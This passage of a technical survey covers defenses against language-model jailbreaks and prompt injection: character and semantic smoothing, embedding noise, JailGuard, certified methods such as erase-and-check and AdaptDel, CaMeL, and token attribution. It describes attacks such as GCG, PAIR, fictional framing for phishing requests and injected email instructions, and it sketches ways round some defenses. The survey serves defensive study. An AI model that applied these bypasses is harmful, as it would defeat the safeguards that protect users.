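GCG cannot attack SmoothLLM directly because it needs gradients, and it cannot compute them through random character changes and a vote. To test an adaptive attack, Robey and colleagues optimized suffixes against an approximation of SmoothLLM that changes tokens instead of characters, then tried them on the real defense. These suffixes were no more successful than ordinary ones. This is some evidence that SmoothLLM resists attackers who rely on gradients, but blocking gradients does nothing against PAIR,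 which uses only the model's answers.

### Fluent attacks and character noise

SmoothLLM depends on attacks being easier to break than ordinary requests. This is true of a GCG suffix, since a few wrong letters can disable it while leaving the request readable. But if the employee asks for a sample phishing email for a character in a novel about office fraud, the model can still understand the story with one letter in twenty wrong. Enough noise to make the story unreadable would also make an ordinary question of the same length unreadable.

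Random perturbation probably also fails against indirect prompt injection, since a stranger's sentence asking the assistant to forward a contract would still work after a few misspellings. Like Llama Guard, SmoothLLM's judge would not help, because a call to the forwarding tool contains nothing harmful in itself.

### Rewriting the meaning

SemanticSmooth replaces the random characters with rewrites that are supposed to preserve the prompt's meaning. *Defending Large Language Models Against Jailbreak Attacks via Semantic Smoothing* (Ji, Hou and colleagues, 2024) uses seven kinds of rewrite: correcting the spelling, changing verbs to the past tense, substituting synonyms, translating into French, summarizing, paraphrasing, and reformatting the text as a structured document. The protected model writes the altered copies itself and answers each one, and the software then takes a majority vote,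 as in SmoothLLM.

The best rewrite depends on the prompt. Spelling correction can remove much of a GCG suffix but hardly changes a request hidden in a well-written story. Summarizing may cut out the story and leave a plain request that the model refuses. Ji and colleagues therefore trained a small network to choose rewrites for each prompt. It learned to favor summarizing and reformatting for attacks, and spelling correction and changes of tense for harmless prompts.

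The following results are for Vicuna. The attacks come from 50 harmful requests and were prepared against the undefended model. The last column shows how often GPT-4 preferred Vicuna's answers to ordinary instructions over those of an older OpenAI model.

| Defense | GCG success | PAIR success | AutoDAN success | Answers preferred |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| None | 100% | 100% | 100% | 86.9% |
| SmoothLLM with swaps | 0% | 46% | 56% | 58.7% |
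| Rewrites chosen at random | 8% | 44% | 44% | 68.2% |
| Summarizing only | 4% | 28% | 28% | 63.1% |
| Rewrites chosen by the trained network | 2% | 20% | 26% | 84.4% |

Choosing rewrites at random was hardly better than SmoothLLM against PAIR. Summarizing explains most of the improvement on fluent attacks but makes answers worse, and the trained network recovers the quality by mostly avoiding severe rewrites of prompts that look harmless. The network is in effect a detector that decides how severely to rewrite a prompt, so it could make the same mistakes as other detectors on unfamiliar phrasing. Its training prompts included GCG and PAIR attacks, though not the ones used for testing. The AutoDAN results are therefore a fairer test, and the defense still reduced that attack's success rate from 100% to 26%.

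Protection was weaker when the attacks ran directly against the defended model. On Vicuna, the defense cut PAIR's success rate from 76% to 34% and AutoDAN's from 90% to 42%. On GPT-3.5, it cut PAIR's rate from 52% to 20%. Semantic rewriting thus handles fluent attacks better than character noise does, but a large share of them still succeed.

This is probably inherent in preserving the meaning. If the meaning persuades the model to answer, a faithful rewrite will keep what makes the attack work. One of the paper's examples is a PAIR prompt that asks for a crime to be explained as part of a story in which crime is legal. The summary drops some of the background but retains the fictional character, the crime, and even the demand that the answer begin with "Sure". The defense works best when the rewriting model happens to leave something out. (An attacker may also be able to write a prompt that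 controls the rewriting, as Jain and colleagues did with their paraphraser.)

GCG suffixes look like gibberish but may carry some meaning. Ji and colleagues had Vicuna paraphrase 100 prompts with GCG suffixes, and 83 of the results contained a recognizable tactic, such as asking for the answer as computer code, in a certain format, or in a cheerful tone. They then showed people one of the model's original answers and two paraphrased prompts, and asked which prompt had produced it. People chose correctly 74% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. So a paraphrase can sometimes translate a suffix into readable language instead of removing it. Paraphrasing still lowered GCG's success rate to 12% in their tests, perhaps because the model refuses more reliably when the tactic is stated openly.

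### Noise in the embeddings

RESTA, the defense that Hase and colleagues propose, leaves the text alone and adds noise to its embeddings, the lists of numbers into which a model converts tokens before processing them. Even a small change to a character can produce a completely different token, whereas a small change to an embedding may leave most of its meaning intact. One version changes an embedding *e* to

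*e* + *z* · *e*/‖*e*‖

where *z* is a random number and ‖*e*‖ is the length of *e*. This makes the embedding longer or shorter without turning it in a new direction, on the theory that direction carries much of the meaning. Other versions add noise in every direction, or only at right angles to the embedding.

RESTA takes a vote on each token instead of on finished answers. If six of ten perturbed copies of the prompt would begin the answer with "Sorry" and four with "Sure", the model writes "Sorry", and all ten continue from there. The voting stops after 20 tokens, and the model writes the rest from the original embeddings, because an answer that begins by refusing usually continues that way. RESTA does not need a judge, but it requires white-box access, so it can't be used with models available only through an API.

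On Vicuna, RESTA reduced GCG's success rate from 94% to 9%, while the preference score for ordinary answers fell only from 61.5% to 57.7%. SmoothLLM reduced the success rate to 7%, but the preference score fell to 27.8%. Against PAIR, RESTA with light noise reduced the success rate from 84% to 50% with almost no loss in the score. Stronger noise reduced it to 30%, but the score fell to 50.3%. When Hase and colleagues combined character noise with the token-by-token vote, GCG still succeeded 44% of the time, which suggests that RESTA's advantage comes largely from adding the noise to the embeddings.

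All these attacks came from a published collection, and none targeted RESTA. An attacker who knew that the vote covers only 20 tokens could ask for a harmless introduction of at least that length, followed by the forbidden content. This might get around the defense, because the model writes the later part without any noise.

### Masking words and restoring them

Self-denoised smoothing hides random words, then asks the protected model to fill in the gaps before answering. The completed text may no longer contain the attacker's exact words, but it is easier to understand than text with gaps. If more than 60% of the words are hidden, the software deletes the gaps instead, since guesses based on so little text could change the meaning completely. *Advancing the Robustness of Large Language Models through Self-Denoised Smoothing* (Ji, Hou and colleagues, 2024), which has the same two lead researchers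 as SemanticSmooth, tested this on Vicuna and measured how often the model explicitly refused.

With 30% of the words masked, Vicuna refused every GCG attack and 86% of PAIR attacks prepared against the undefended model. With the best SmoothLLM settings, it refused 86% of the GCG attacks and 72% of the PAIR attacks. When PAIR attacked the defended model directly, Vicuna refused 68% of attacks with self-denoised smoothing and 56% with SmoothLLM, compared with 28% with no defense.

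Masking without filling the gaps also did well, with refusal rates of 78% on the prepared PAIR attacks and 66% on the direct ones. Restoring the words therefore contributed only a small part of the gain against PAIR. The measure favors restoration, because a confused reply counts as a failure even when it is harmless. SmoothLLM's refusal rate on GCG dropped from 86% to 24% as its noise rose from 10% to 30%. Ji and colleagues attribute such declines to the model no longer understanding the prompt.

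### Disagreement as an alarm

*JailGuard* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) also makes altered copies, but uses disagreement among the answers as a sign of an attack. It is designed for both jailbreaks and injections, and for images as well as text. In one of the paper's examples, a company uses a model to identify spam, and a scam message includes an instruction that makes the model answer "Not spam". Nothing in that answer looks harmful, but if small changes to the message break the instruction in some copies, the model will label those copies as spam, and the answers will conflict.

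JailGuard normally makes eight copies by adding punctuation, translating the text into another language and back, or inserting a mask marker into words, more often in sentences that repeat the prompt's most frequent words. It converts each answer into a vector and measures how similar every pair is. The similarities between one answer and all the others, divided by their total, form a distribution *Qᵢ*. The software then compares these distributions using the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how different two distributions are:

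*D*(*Qᵢ* ‖ *Qⱼ*) = Σ *Qᵢ*(*x*) log(*Qᵢ*(*x*)/*Qⱼ*(*x*))

JailGuard flags the prompt if the divergence between any two answers exceeds 0.02. Suppose there are three answers, two with a similarity of 0.95 to each other and a third with a similarity of 0.6 to both. The largest divergence is a little over 0.1, so JailGuard flags the prompt. If the third answer had a similarity of 0.9 to both, the largest divergence would be about 0.004 and the prompt would pass. JailGuard also flags any prompt whose copies all lead to refusals, because the refusals would otherwise be similar enough to pass.

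This rule can catch attacks that a majority vote would let through. Suppose again that each copy defeats an attack with probability 0.4, and that the copies that defeat it give clearly different answers from those that don't. All eight copies let the attack through with probability 0.6⁸, about 0.017, so JailGuard would catch the attack about 98% of the time. Even if that probability of defeating the attack were 0.1 per copy, JailGuard would catch it more than half the time. It would miss an attack that works on every copy and produces the same answer each time. A short, plainly worded injection might do this without any optimization.

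On 4,000 attacks known to work against GPT-3.5 and 6,000 harmless prompts, JailGuard caught 86% of the attacks. SmoothLLM caught 45% at best, partly because half of the attacks were injections, which its check for refusal phrases does not detect. But the published precision implies that JailGuard flagged about 14% of the harmless prompts, compared with about 6% for SmoothLLM. At that rate, someone who receives fifty emails a day would see about seven false alarms. Responses can disagree even when there is no attack, because some questions have several good answers.

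Zhang and colleagues also tested attackers who know how JailGuard chooses which sentences to alter more heavily. These attackers add harmless text full of frequent words to draw the alterations away from the attack. The detection rate on 200 attacks fell from 90% to 84% for the most affected kind of alteration. The attackers did not try to make the eight answers agree, which would be a more direct way to avoid detection.

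## What a certified guarantee proves about a prompt

Unlike the test results for filters and random perturbation, a certificate covers every attack in a stated set. It has three parts: a set of allowed changes to a prompt, a property that must still hold after any of those changes, and a probability. In symbols, for a prompt *x* and the set *B*(*x*) of its altered versions,

Pr[the property holds for *x*′] ≥ *p*, for every *x*′ in *B*(*x*)

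A certified guarantee might prove that a filter still flags every prompt made by adding up to 20 tokens to the end of a prompt *x*. The certified radius is the largest change the proof covers.

The percentages reported with certificates measure different things. If a randomized defense stops an attack with a probability of at least 97%, an attacker who tries 100 times may get through about three times. A confidence level of 99.9% means that the sampling used in the proof may produce a false certificate once in 1,000 cases. A certified accuracy of 92% means that the guarantee holds for only 92% of the examples in a test set.

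### Randomized smoothing, from images to text

Many of these certificates come from randomized smoothing, which decides by a vote over many randomly altered copies of an input. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter gave the standard version for images in 2019. The software adds Gaussian noise, random numbers drawn from a bell curve, to every pixel value and classifies each noisy copy. Suppose a share *p* of the copies receives the correct label. Delattre, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Certified Robustness under Heterogeneous Perturbations via Hybrid Randomized Smoothing*, give the smallest share that can remain after an attacker moves the image by a distance *δ*:

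Φ(Φ⁻¹(*p*) − *δ*/*σ*)

Here *σ* is the standard deviation of the noise, and Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the bell curve. The correct label keeps its majority while *δ* is below *σ*Φ⁻¹(*p*). With *σ* = 0.5 and *p* = 0.99, this radius is about 1.16. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, the label keeps its majority even if an attacker changes one value completely, or every value in a 224-by-224 color image by almost 0.003. The proof holds for any classifier because it relies on the fact that two nearby images produce largely the same noisy copies.

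Gaussian noise can't be added directly to text because tokens are separate vocabulary entries, with no entry partway between "contract" and "invoice". An attacker can also make a text longer, while an image classifier normally receives images of a fixed size. A defender can add the noise to the embeddings instead, but the resulting certificate covers only small changes to the embeddings. Huang, Ohrimenko and colleagues (2025) point out in *AdaptDel* that such certificates typically fail to cover even one inserted or deleted token.

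Text defenses therefore delete, mask or replace tokens at random. The argument from overlapping copies still works, but it no longer gives a simple formula. Suppose, with invented figures, that random deletion turns a harmful prompt into text A with probability 0.4, B with probability 0.3 or C with probability 0.3. After an attack, the probabilities of A, B and C are 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3, and the rest of the time deletion produces some new text. The defender knows only that a filter flags 70% of the shortened copies of the original prompt, so the flagged texts could be A and B, or A and C. In the worst case they are A and B, because the attack has made both rarer, and the filter misses every new text. The filter is therefore guaranteed to flag at least 0.1 + 0.2 = 0.3 of the copies after the attack.

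*Towards the Worst-case Robustness of Large Language Models* (2025) treats this search for the worst case as a knapsack problem, which involves choosing items by weight and value. If the filter returns a number between 0 and 1, a greedy method solves the problem by taking the texts in order of how much rarer the attack makes them. If the filter returns only yes or no, a slower method called dynamic programming can give a higher guaranteed minimum.

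A majority vote would not flag an input if only 30% of its copies were judged unsafe. Delattre and colleagues instead flag an input when this share exceeds a much lower threshold. This increases the certified radius, but it can also flag harmless inputs whose copies only occasionally look unsafe. They apply the method to prompts that combine an image with text, which can be unsafe together even if each part is harmless alone. Separate certificates for the two parts are not enough, because an attacker can stay within both limits and still change the joint verdict.

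### Erase-and-check

*Certifying LLM Safety against Adversarial Prompting* (Kumar, Agarwal and colleagues, 2023) presents erase-and-check, which gives a guarantee without random noise or a vote. The method is designed for jailbreaks that add tokens to a harmful request. The simplest version covers tokens added at the end. A safety filter checks the whole prompt, then the prompt without its last token, then without its last two, and so on, erasing up to *d* tokens. Erase-and-check rejects the prompt if the filter flags any of these texts.

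Suppose the employee asks for a phishing email and adds a GCG suffix of 14 tokens. With *d* = 20, the fifteenth text that the filter checks is the plain request without the suffix. If the filter flags the plain request, the software rejects the prompt whatever the 14 tokens are. It does not need to know where the suffix starts, because it tries every possible starting point within the limit. For a harmful request *P* and any suffix *α* of at most *d* tokens,

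Pr[erase-and-check rejects *P* + *α*] ≥ Pr[the filter flags *P*]

The detection rate under attack is therefore at least the filter's detection rate on unaltered harmful prompts, which a defender can measure without generating any adversarial suffixes. When Kumar and colleagues used Llama 2 as the filter, it flagged 92% of the 520 harmful requests in AdvBench. DistilBERT, a much smaller classifier, flagged all 120 requests held back from its training. These are also the certified detection rates. Without erasing, GCG needed only 12 tokens to reduce DistilBERT's detection rate from 100% to zero.

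The number of checks depends on where the attacker may put the tokens. This table counts them for a received prompt of 40 tokens, including any that the attacker added:

| Position of the added tokens | Checks for up to 3 tokens | Checks for up to 20 tokens |
|---|---:|---:|
| At the end | 4 | 21 |
| In one block anywhere | 118 | 611 |
| Scattered anywhere | 10,701 | about 619 billion |

Erasing up to three scattered tokens from a 40-token prompt requires 10,701 checks: one of the whole prompt, 40 with one token erased, 780 with two and 9,880 with three. With DistilBERT as the filter, erasing up to six scattered tokens took 28 seconds per prompt, compared with 0.01 seconds for a single check. The test prompts averaged only about 15 tokens.

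More checks also give the filter more chances to wrongly flag a harmless prompt. If each check had an independent 0.1% chance of a false alarm, 21 checks would flag about 2% of harmless prompts and 10,701 checks would flag nearly all of them. Real errors are not independent, because the shortened texts resemble one another. Kumar and colleagues also trained DistilBERT on shortened harmless prompts to reduce false alarms. DistilBERT passed 98% of harmless prompts when the filter erased suffixes. Llama 2 passed 97%, but its accuracy fell faster when the filter erased blocks from the middle. The harmless prompts were requests such as "Describe the life and contributions of Marie Curie", so the filter may pass a smaller share of work emails about fraud or security.

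Erase-and-check can certify longer suffixes than a majority vote because it rejects a prompt if even one of the shortened texts is flagged. Kumar and colleagues show that a majority vote over the same texts cannot certify a suffix longer than *d*/2, which is ten tokens when *d* is 20. They can use the stricter rule because they only certify that harmful prompts stay flagged. They do not certify that harmless prompts stay unflagged, since a user has little reason to make their own prompt look harmful. But a stranger might have a reason to, and if the email assistant applied this rule to the whole inbox, one email asking for bomb instructions could stop the user from getting any summary.

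Three faster versions lose the guarantee. RandEC checks a random sample of the shortened texts. When it checked 30% of them, it caught more than 90% of GCG attacks, probably because removing most of a suffix often works as well as removing all of it. GreedyEC repeatedly erases the token whose removal most increases the filter's score for harmfulness, and it caught over 94% of attacks after nine rounds. GradEC uses the filter's gradients to choose the tokens and caught 76%. GreedyEC and GradEC are close to attribution, since they estimate which tokens keep the filter from detecting the harmful request.

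### SmoothLLM's two certificates

SmoothLLM changes random characters in several copies of a prompt and takes a vote over the answers. Its certificate depends on Robey and colleagues' assumption that the attack suffix is *k*-unstable, meaning the jailbreak fails whenever at least *k* characters of the suffix change.

The probability that one altered copy defeats the attack then follows from counting. Suppose the prompt has *m* characters, *s* of them in the suffix, and SmoothLLM changes *M* characters at random positions. The probability that at least *k* of the changes fall in the suffix is

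*a* = Σ C(*s*, *i*) C(*m* − *s*, *M* − *i*) / C(*m*, *M*), summed from *i* = *k* to the smaller of *M* and *s*

Each term counts the ways to place *i* changes in the suffix and the rest elsewhere. Substituting *a* into the usual binomial sum for a majority vote gives the certified probability that the defense succeeds, counting a tie as a success.

Kumarappan and Mehrotra (2025), in *Towards Realistic Guarantees*, consider a 240-character prompt that ends in a 100-character suffix. If SmoothLLM changes 10% of the characters, or 24, an average of ten will be in the suffix. With *k* = 8, *a* is about 0.86, and a vote over ten copies defeats the attack with 99.9% probability.

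Taken literally, the assumption of *k*-instability is hardly ever true, because it requires the jailbreak to fail for every suffix of the same length that differs from the original in at least *k* characters. If GCG can find a second suffix that works for the same request, the two will probably differ in far more than eight characters, so neither is 8-unstable. SmoothLLM's random changes are very unlikely to turn one suffix into the other, which suggests that the definition should refer to random changes instead of all possible ones.

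Kumarappan and Mehrotra make this correction by calling a suffix (*k*, *ε*)-unstable if the jailbreak succeeds with probability at most *ε* when SmoothLLM's random changes alter at least *k* of the suffix's characters. The probability that one copy defeats the attack is then at least (1 − *ε*)*a*. In the example above, *ε* = 0.05 lowers this probability to 0.82 and the guarantee for ten copies to 99.6%. If half the altered suffixes still worked, the guarantee would fall to 45%. Setting *ε* to zero restores the original certificate.

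To estimate *ε*, they measured how often GCG and PAIR attacks still succeeded after different numbers of changes, using the 7-billion-parameter versions of Llama 2 and Vicuna. The success rate declined gradually and did not reach zero. For GCG on Llama 2 with random swaps, they fitted the curve

0.292*e*^(−0.376*i*) + 0.013

where *i* is the number of changed characters. The curve falls below 5% at six changes and never goes below 1.3%. They use it to set *k* = 6 and *ε* = 0.05 for an organization that wants to stop 95% of attacks, and recommend ten copies. By their own formula, two copies would be enough.

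Taking *ε* from this curve is risky because, as with the voting arithmetic, an average over many attacks can hide a suffix that survives every alteration. Extra copies don't help against such a suffix. A defender would need to estimate *ε* separately for each suffix, which is impossible for one nobody has seen.

The new certificate also does not prove that the next attack will resemble the measured ones. Kumarappan and Mehrotra exclude attackers who adapt the suffix to the defense, and note that PAIR would need a higher *k* than GCG for the same *ε*. PAIR rewrites the whole request, so it is unclear which characters should count as the suffix. The certificate is more useful for predicting how SmoothLLM will do against familiar attacks than as a guarantee against new ones.

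### Random deletion at an adaptable rate

AdaptDel certifies a text classifier against edits within a limited edit distance, the smallest number of token insertions, deletions and substitutions that turn one text into another. It randomly deletes tokens from many copies of a text, classifies what is left and takes a vote. Deletion alone covers all three kinds of edit because two similar texts can become identical after losing the tokens that differ.

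The effect of substitutions is easy to calculate. Suppose each token has a probability *ψ* of deletion, and an attacker replaces *r* tokens. With probability *ψ*^*r*, the deletion removes all of the replaced tokens, and the shortened text could equally have come from the original. If a share *μ* of the original's copies receives the correct label, the share after the attack is at least

*μ* − (1 − *ψ*^*r*)

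With *ψ* = 0.9 and *μ* = 0.99, the minimum is 0.52 after six substitutions and 0.47 after seven, so the certified radius is six, ignoring sampling error. This radius requires the classifier to classify the text correctly 99% of the time from only a tenth of the tokens.

Longer texts can usually lose a larger proportion of their tokens without becoming unrecognizable. Huang and colleagues therefore make the deletion rate depend on the length |*x*|. In their experiments, AdaptDel uses

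*ψ*(*x*) = max(*ψ*₀, 1 − *k*/|*x*|)

so that about *k* tokens remain in a long text, however long it is. The minimum rate *ψ*₀ applies to short ones. With *k* = 20, the deletion rate is 90% for a text of 200 tokens and 98% for one of 1,000. If the classifier were still right 99% of the time, the radius for the longer text would be 33 substitutions instead of six. Insertions and deletions are harder to certify because they change the length and therefore the deletion rate, and the proof again leads to a knapsack problem. A variant called AdaptDel+ groups texts by length and searches for the best number of tokens to keep in each group.

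Huang and colleagues tested both versions with the classifier RoBERTa on two sets of reviews, a collection of spam and ordinary email, and a set of reliable and unreliable news. Compared with earlier methods that use a fixed rate, the mean certified radius rose by over 50% on average, and accuracy on unaltered text fell by 0 to 2%. They also report that the typical number of texts covered by the certificate grew by up to 30 orders of magnitude. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens and a text of a few hundred tokens, each additional edit multiplies the number of possible texts by a million or more, so this increase may represent only about five additional edits.

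This certificate has the fewest hidden assumptions of the newer ones. The proof holds for any base classifier, up to the stated confidence in the sampling. The certificate has not been shown to work for jailbreaks, and it may be harder to use there because a harmful request may depend on one or two words that random deletion will usually remove, whereas a movie review usually contains several words that reveal its sentiment.

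### Synonyms and masked tokens

*CluCERT* (Wang, Jin and colleagues, 2026) certifies a language model's answers against word substitutions. A language model first removes less important words from the input. CluCERT then makes 1,000 copies, replaces random words in each with synonyms, and groups the copies by meaning. It counts votes only from the largest group, on the assumption that copies whose meaning has changed will fall into smaller groups.

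The proof starts with a text of *n* words, of which each copy keeps *s* and hides the others. If an attacker changes *d* words, the probability that a copy keeps at least one of them is

Δ = 1 − C(*n* − *d*, *s*) / C(*n*, *s*)

For one changed word, Δ is *s*/*n*. The attack can lower the correct answer's share of votes by at most *γ*Δ and raise another answer's share by at most the same amount, where *γ* measures how often the model's answer changes when a copy contains a changed word. The correct answer is safe if it leads by more than 2*γ*Δ.

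With GPT-3.5 as the model, the average certified radius was 1.58 words on movie-review sentences, 3.51 on news topics and 1.16 on school math problems. On Vicuna, Wang, Jin and colleagues measured accuracy on unaltered text of 91.0% for the reviews and 84.3% for the news. Two standard attacks that alter words still changed Vicuna's answer in 27% to 41% of cases. These tests are about wrong answers to classification questions, so they do not establish a radius for jailbreaks.

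Even these small radii depend on steps that the proof doesn't cover. The proof requires that hidden words cannot affect a copy, but the software appears to choose each synonym based on the word it hides, so an attacker who changes that word also changes the synonym. The proof also bounds a vote over all copies, whereas the software counts only the largest group, and the attacker's words can affect which copies belong to it. The estimate of *γ* assumes that the model's answer is independent of whether a copy keeps a changed word. Finally, the radius applies to the input after the language model has shortened it, and nothing guarantees that the model will remove the same words after an attack.

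Cheng, Yang and colleagues (2026) address jailbreaks in *Provable Defense Framework for LLM Jailbreaks via Noise-Augumented Alignment*. Their defense prevents the model from attending to random tokens in the user's text, leaves the developer's template intact, and then takes a vote on whether to refuse. Because language models normally complete text, they first fine-tune the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 to recognize harmful requests from the remaining tokens.

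The paper reports that, with 70% of tokens kept, GCG's success rate fell from 84.2% to 1.2% and the average certified radius was 14.6 tokens. Benign accuracy was 94.1%, compared with 96.5% without the defense. The paper describes benign accuracy as a score on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, but a second table gives an MMLU accuracy of 67.9% for the same setting.

The certified radius does not follow from the proof. Let *ρ* be the probability that a copy contains none of the changed tokens. The proof shows the verdict is safe if its lead in the vote exceeds 2(1 − *ρ*). The theorem and the algorithm use a weaker requirement, a lead above 1 − 2*ρ*. When each copy keeps 70% of the tokens, *ρ* is 0.3 for a single changed token, so the proved condition requires a lead of more than 1.4. No lead can exceed 1, so the certified radius under the proved condition is zero.

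For example, suppose a model refuses a harmful request unless it contains one particular word, and an attacker replaces another word with that one. The word appears in 70% of the copies, so the majority vote is to comply. The weaker requirement can't produce the reported figure either, because even if all 100,000 sampled copies agreed, it would allow at most seven changed tokens at the stated confidence level.

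Keeping fewer tokens makes a valid certificate possible, but only for a few changed tokens. With 10% kept, the proved condition allows at most six, compared with a reported median of 28, and accuracy on MMLU drops to 34.2%, not far above the 25% expected from guessing on its four-choice questions. The low success rate of GCG may still be a real experimental result, since measuring it does not depend on the proof, but it should not count as a certificate.

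### What the certified set leaves out

Edit distance is a poor measure of how much an attack changes a text's meaning. Deleting "not" from "do not send this contract outside the company" reverses the instruction with one edit. Replacing the recipient's name in an email can redirect a confidential document with one or two edits. Conversely, someone can rewrite a request completely without changing its meaning. Huang and colleagues acknowledge that edit distance is only a syntactic substitute for attacks that preserve meaning.

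The employee who wants a phishing email can get around the guarantee by rewording the request. Erase-and-check's theorem covers only the plain request with extra tokens added. If the employee replaces even one word, the original request is no longer among the texts the filter checks, and the theorem does not apply. Recasting the request as a story about office fraud changes far more of the wording. The filter might still recognize the new version, but that depends on how well it generalizes, not on the proof. Kumar and colleagues list changes to the harmful request itself as future work.

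A certificate also depends on the accuracy of the filter or judge behind it. If Llama 2 misses a harmful request in its plain form, the certificate does not cover that request. The 100% figure for DistilBERT comes from 120 prompts, so it is still consistent with a true miss rate of about 2.5%. An attacker will also look for prompts the filter misses instead of sampling from AdvBench.

Randomized smoothing can certify a wrong verdict. Suppose a spam detector labels a fraudulent email as harmless and gives the same label to 99% of its shortened copies. The software will calculate a large radius and correctly certify that small edits leave the label unchanged, even though the label is wrong. In their experiments, Huang and colleagues assign such texts a radius of zero because they have the correct labels, which a working email assistant would not have.

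The certified property may be only a stand-in for safety. One certificate in *Towards the Worst-case Robustness of Large Language Models* concerns the probability that the model does not output "sure". If that probability is above 1 − 1/*V*, where *V* is the number of tokens in the vocabulary, "sure" has a probability below 1/*V* and cannot be the most likely token. This is a precise result about attacks that aim for "Sure, here is", but a harmful answer can begin with another word.

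A certified radius is even less useful against indirect prompt injection, because an attacker writes the whole email, so there is no clean version to count edits from.

### Guarantees from the design of the system

A designer can avoid the problem of edit distance by restricting what outside text can do, instead of trying to recognize attacks. CaMeL, which Debenedetti and colleagues proposed in 2025, does this for agents. It uses two language models and an interpreter, ordinary software that runs a program step by step. The first model reads only the user's request and writes a program to carry it out. The second extracts information from outside text but cannot call tools.

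Suppose the user asks the assistant to summarize the inbox and send the summary to Dana. Without seeing the messages, the first model writes a program that fetches them, has the second model summarize them, and emails the result to Dana. If the stranger's email contains an instruction to forward a contract, the instruction may fool the second model, but that model can only return text for the summary. The program has no step that forwards the contract, and the email cannot add one.

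Even when the steps are fixed, an attacker can influence a tool call if the tool uses a value from outside text. For example, if the user asks the assistant to send the contract to whoever requested it in the latest email, the program must take the recipient's address from that email, which the attacker may have written. CaMeL's interpreter therefore labels each value with its source and who may read it, and checks these labels against a security policy before each tool call. A policy might allow the assistant to send a contract only to people who already have access to it, and require the user's approval for anyone else.

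If CaMeL's guarantee is stated as a certificate, the allowed set contains any outside text of any length, and the property is that the agent takes no action the policy forbids. The guarantee holds even if neither model recognizes an injection, provided that the interpreter is correct, the labels are accurate, the policy is suitable and the user's request is trustworthy. CaMeL doesn't protect against jailbreaks because it trusts the user's request, even when the user is an employee asking for a phishing email.

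The property also doesn't guarantee that the attack fails. The second model can still write a false summary that describes a fraudulent invoice as urgent, and the policy may allow it to send that summary to Dana. An overly loose policy permits harmful actions, while an overly strict one interrupts the user so often that they may approve requests without reading them.

CaMeL also restricts what an agent can do for its user. The first model plans without reading outside text, so it has difficulty with tasks whose steps depend on that text, such as "do everything on the to-do list in this file". The program can include choices that the first model anticipated, but the contents of a document cannot freely determine which tools are used next. An ordinary agent can follow the list because outside text can change its plan, which also makes it possible for the agent to follow an injected instruction.

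## Scoring which words of a prompt drive the answer

Token-level attribution tries to identify hostile text by scoring individual words or tokens, whereas CaMeL limits what such text can do without identifying it. A defender can delete or weaken the highest-scoring tokens and run the model again. Most of this work deals with jailbreaks, in the hope that the model will refuse a harmful request once the words that disguise it are gone.

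### Three ways to score a word

Suppose the employee who wants a phishing email types "Draft phishing email (fictional, hypothetical)". Let *F* be a number that measures the model's readiness to answer, so that the model complies when *F* is above zero. In an invented model,

*F* = 8[1 − (1 − *a*)(1 − *b*)] − 6*c* + 5*d*

Here *a*, *b*, *c* and *d* stand for "fictional", "hypothetical", "phishing" and "email". Each is 1 if the word is present and 0 if it isn't, and "draft" has no effect. The disguising words, "fictional" and "hypothetical", add 8 to the score whether one or both are present. The full prompt scores 7, so the model answers it, but the plain request "Draft phishing email" scores −1, so the model refuses.

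Feature ablation is the leave-one-out score, applied here to *F* instead of a log-probability. With *N* for the full set of words, the score of word *i* is

*F*(*N*) − *F*(*N* without *i*)

Removing "email" lowers *F* from 7 to 2, so "email" scores 5. Removing only "fictional" or only "hypothetical" doesn't change *F* because the other word is still there. Both disguising words therefore score zero, although together they turned a refusal into an answer.

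Gradient saliency usually scores a word by ‖∇*F*‖, the length of the gradient with respect to the word's embedding *xᵢ*. In the invented model, each word has a single number instead of an embedding. The gradient for "fictional" is 8(1 − *b*), which is zero while "hypothetical" is present, so gradients miss the disguise too. Gradients are faster to compute than ablation scores because one backward pass gives the gradient for every token, whereas ablation needs a separate run for each.

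Shapley values come from cooperative game theory, where they divide a payoff among players who earned it together. The calculation adds the words one at a time in some order, notes how much each word changes the score when it arrives, and averages over all possible orders. For a prompt of *n* words,

φ*ᵢ* = Σ [|*S*|! (*n* − |*S*| − 1)! / *n*!] [*F*(*S* with *i*) − *F*(*S*)]

The sum runs over every set *S* of the other words, and the factorials give the share of orders in which exactly those words come before *i*. "Fictional" adds 8 in the half of the orders where it comes before "hypothetical" and nothing in the other half, so its Shapley value is 4.

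| Word | Feature ablation | Gradient | Shapley value |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Draft | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| phishing | −6 | −6 | −6 |
| email | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| fictional | 0 | 0 | 4 |
| hypothetical | 0 | 0 | 4 |

The Shapley values add up to 7, the full difference between the prompt and an empty text. Computing them exactly is practical for five words, which have only 32 subsets, but a 40-token prompt has about a trillion. Software therefore estimates the values from a random sample of the orders.

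### Token Highlighter

Like GCG, many jailbreaks try to make the model begin with an agreeable phrase. Hu, Chen and Ho (2025), in *Token Highlighter*, look for the tokens with the most influence on such a beginning. Their software computes the probability that the protected model would reply "Sure, I'd like to help you with this", without making the model write it. It then scores each token embedding *xᵢ* by the length of the gradient

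Influence(*xᵢ*) = ‖∇ log *P*(*y* | *x*)‖

where *y* is the agreeable sentence, *x* is the prompt, and the gradient is with respect to *xᵢ*. The software takes the quarter of the tokens with the highest scores and multiplies their embeddings by a number *β*, set to 0.3 for Vicuna and 0.5 for Llama 2. In a 20-token prompt, it would shrink five tokens. The model then answers the altered prompt. The whole defense adds one forward and one backward pass to the normal cost of an answer.

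Hu and colleagues call this step soft removal. They preferred it to deletion because earlier work had found that deleting tokens considerably worsened answers to harmless prompts. They tested the method on Vicuna and Llama 2 against six kinds of jailbreak, including GCG, AutoDAN and PAIR. They report that it defended well and that the models still performed competently on AlpacaEval. Their comparison includes a control that shrinks randomly chosen tokens, which is useful because SmoothLLM had already shown that random perturbation is enough to break many GCG suffixes.

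The method does not check whether a prompt is an attack, so it shrinks a quarter of the tokens in every prompt. In a harmless request, the most influential tokens may well be those that describe what the user wants. Hu and colleagues report on their project page that shrinking a larger share of the tokens lowers both the attack success rate and the quality of ordinary answers.

The length of a gradient also ignores its sign. In the table, "phishing" has the longest gradient even though it makes the model less willing to answer. Shrinking its strength from 1 to 0.3 would raise *F* from 7 to 11.2. For a real embedding, shrinking changes the log-probability of the agreeable sentence by approximately

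−(1 − *β*) *xᵢ* · ∇ log *P*(*y* | *x*)

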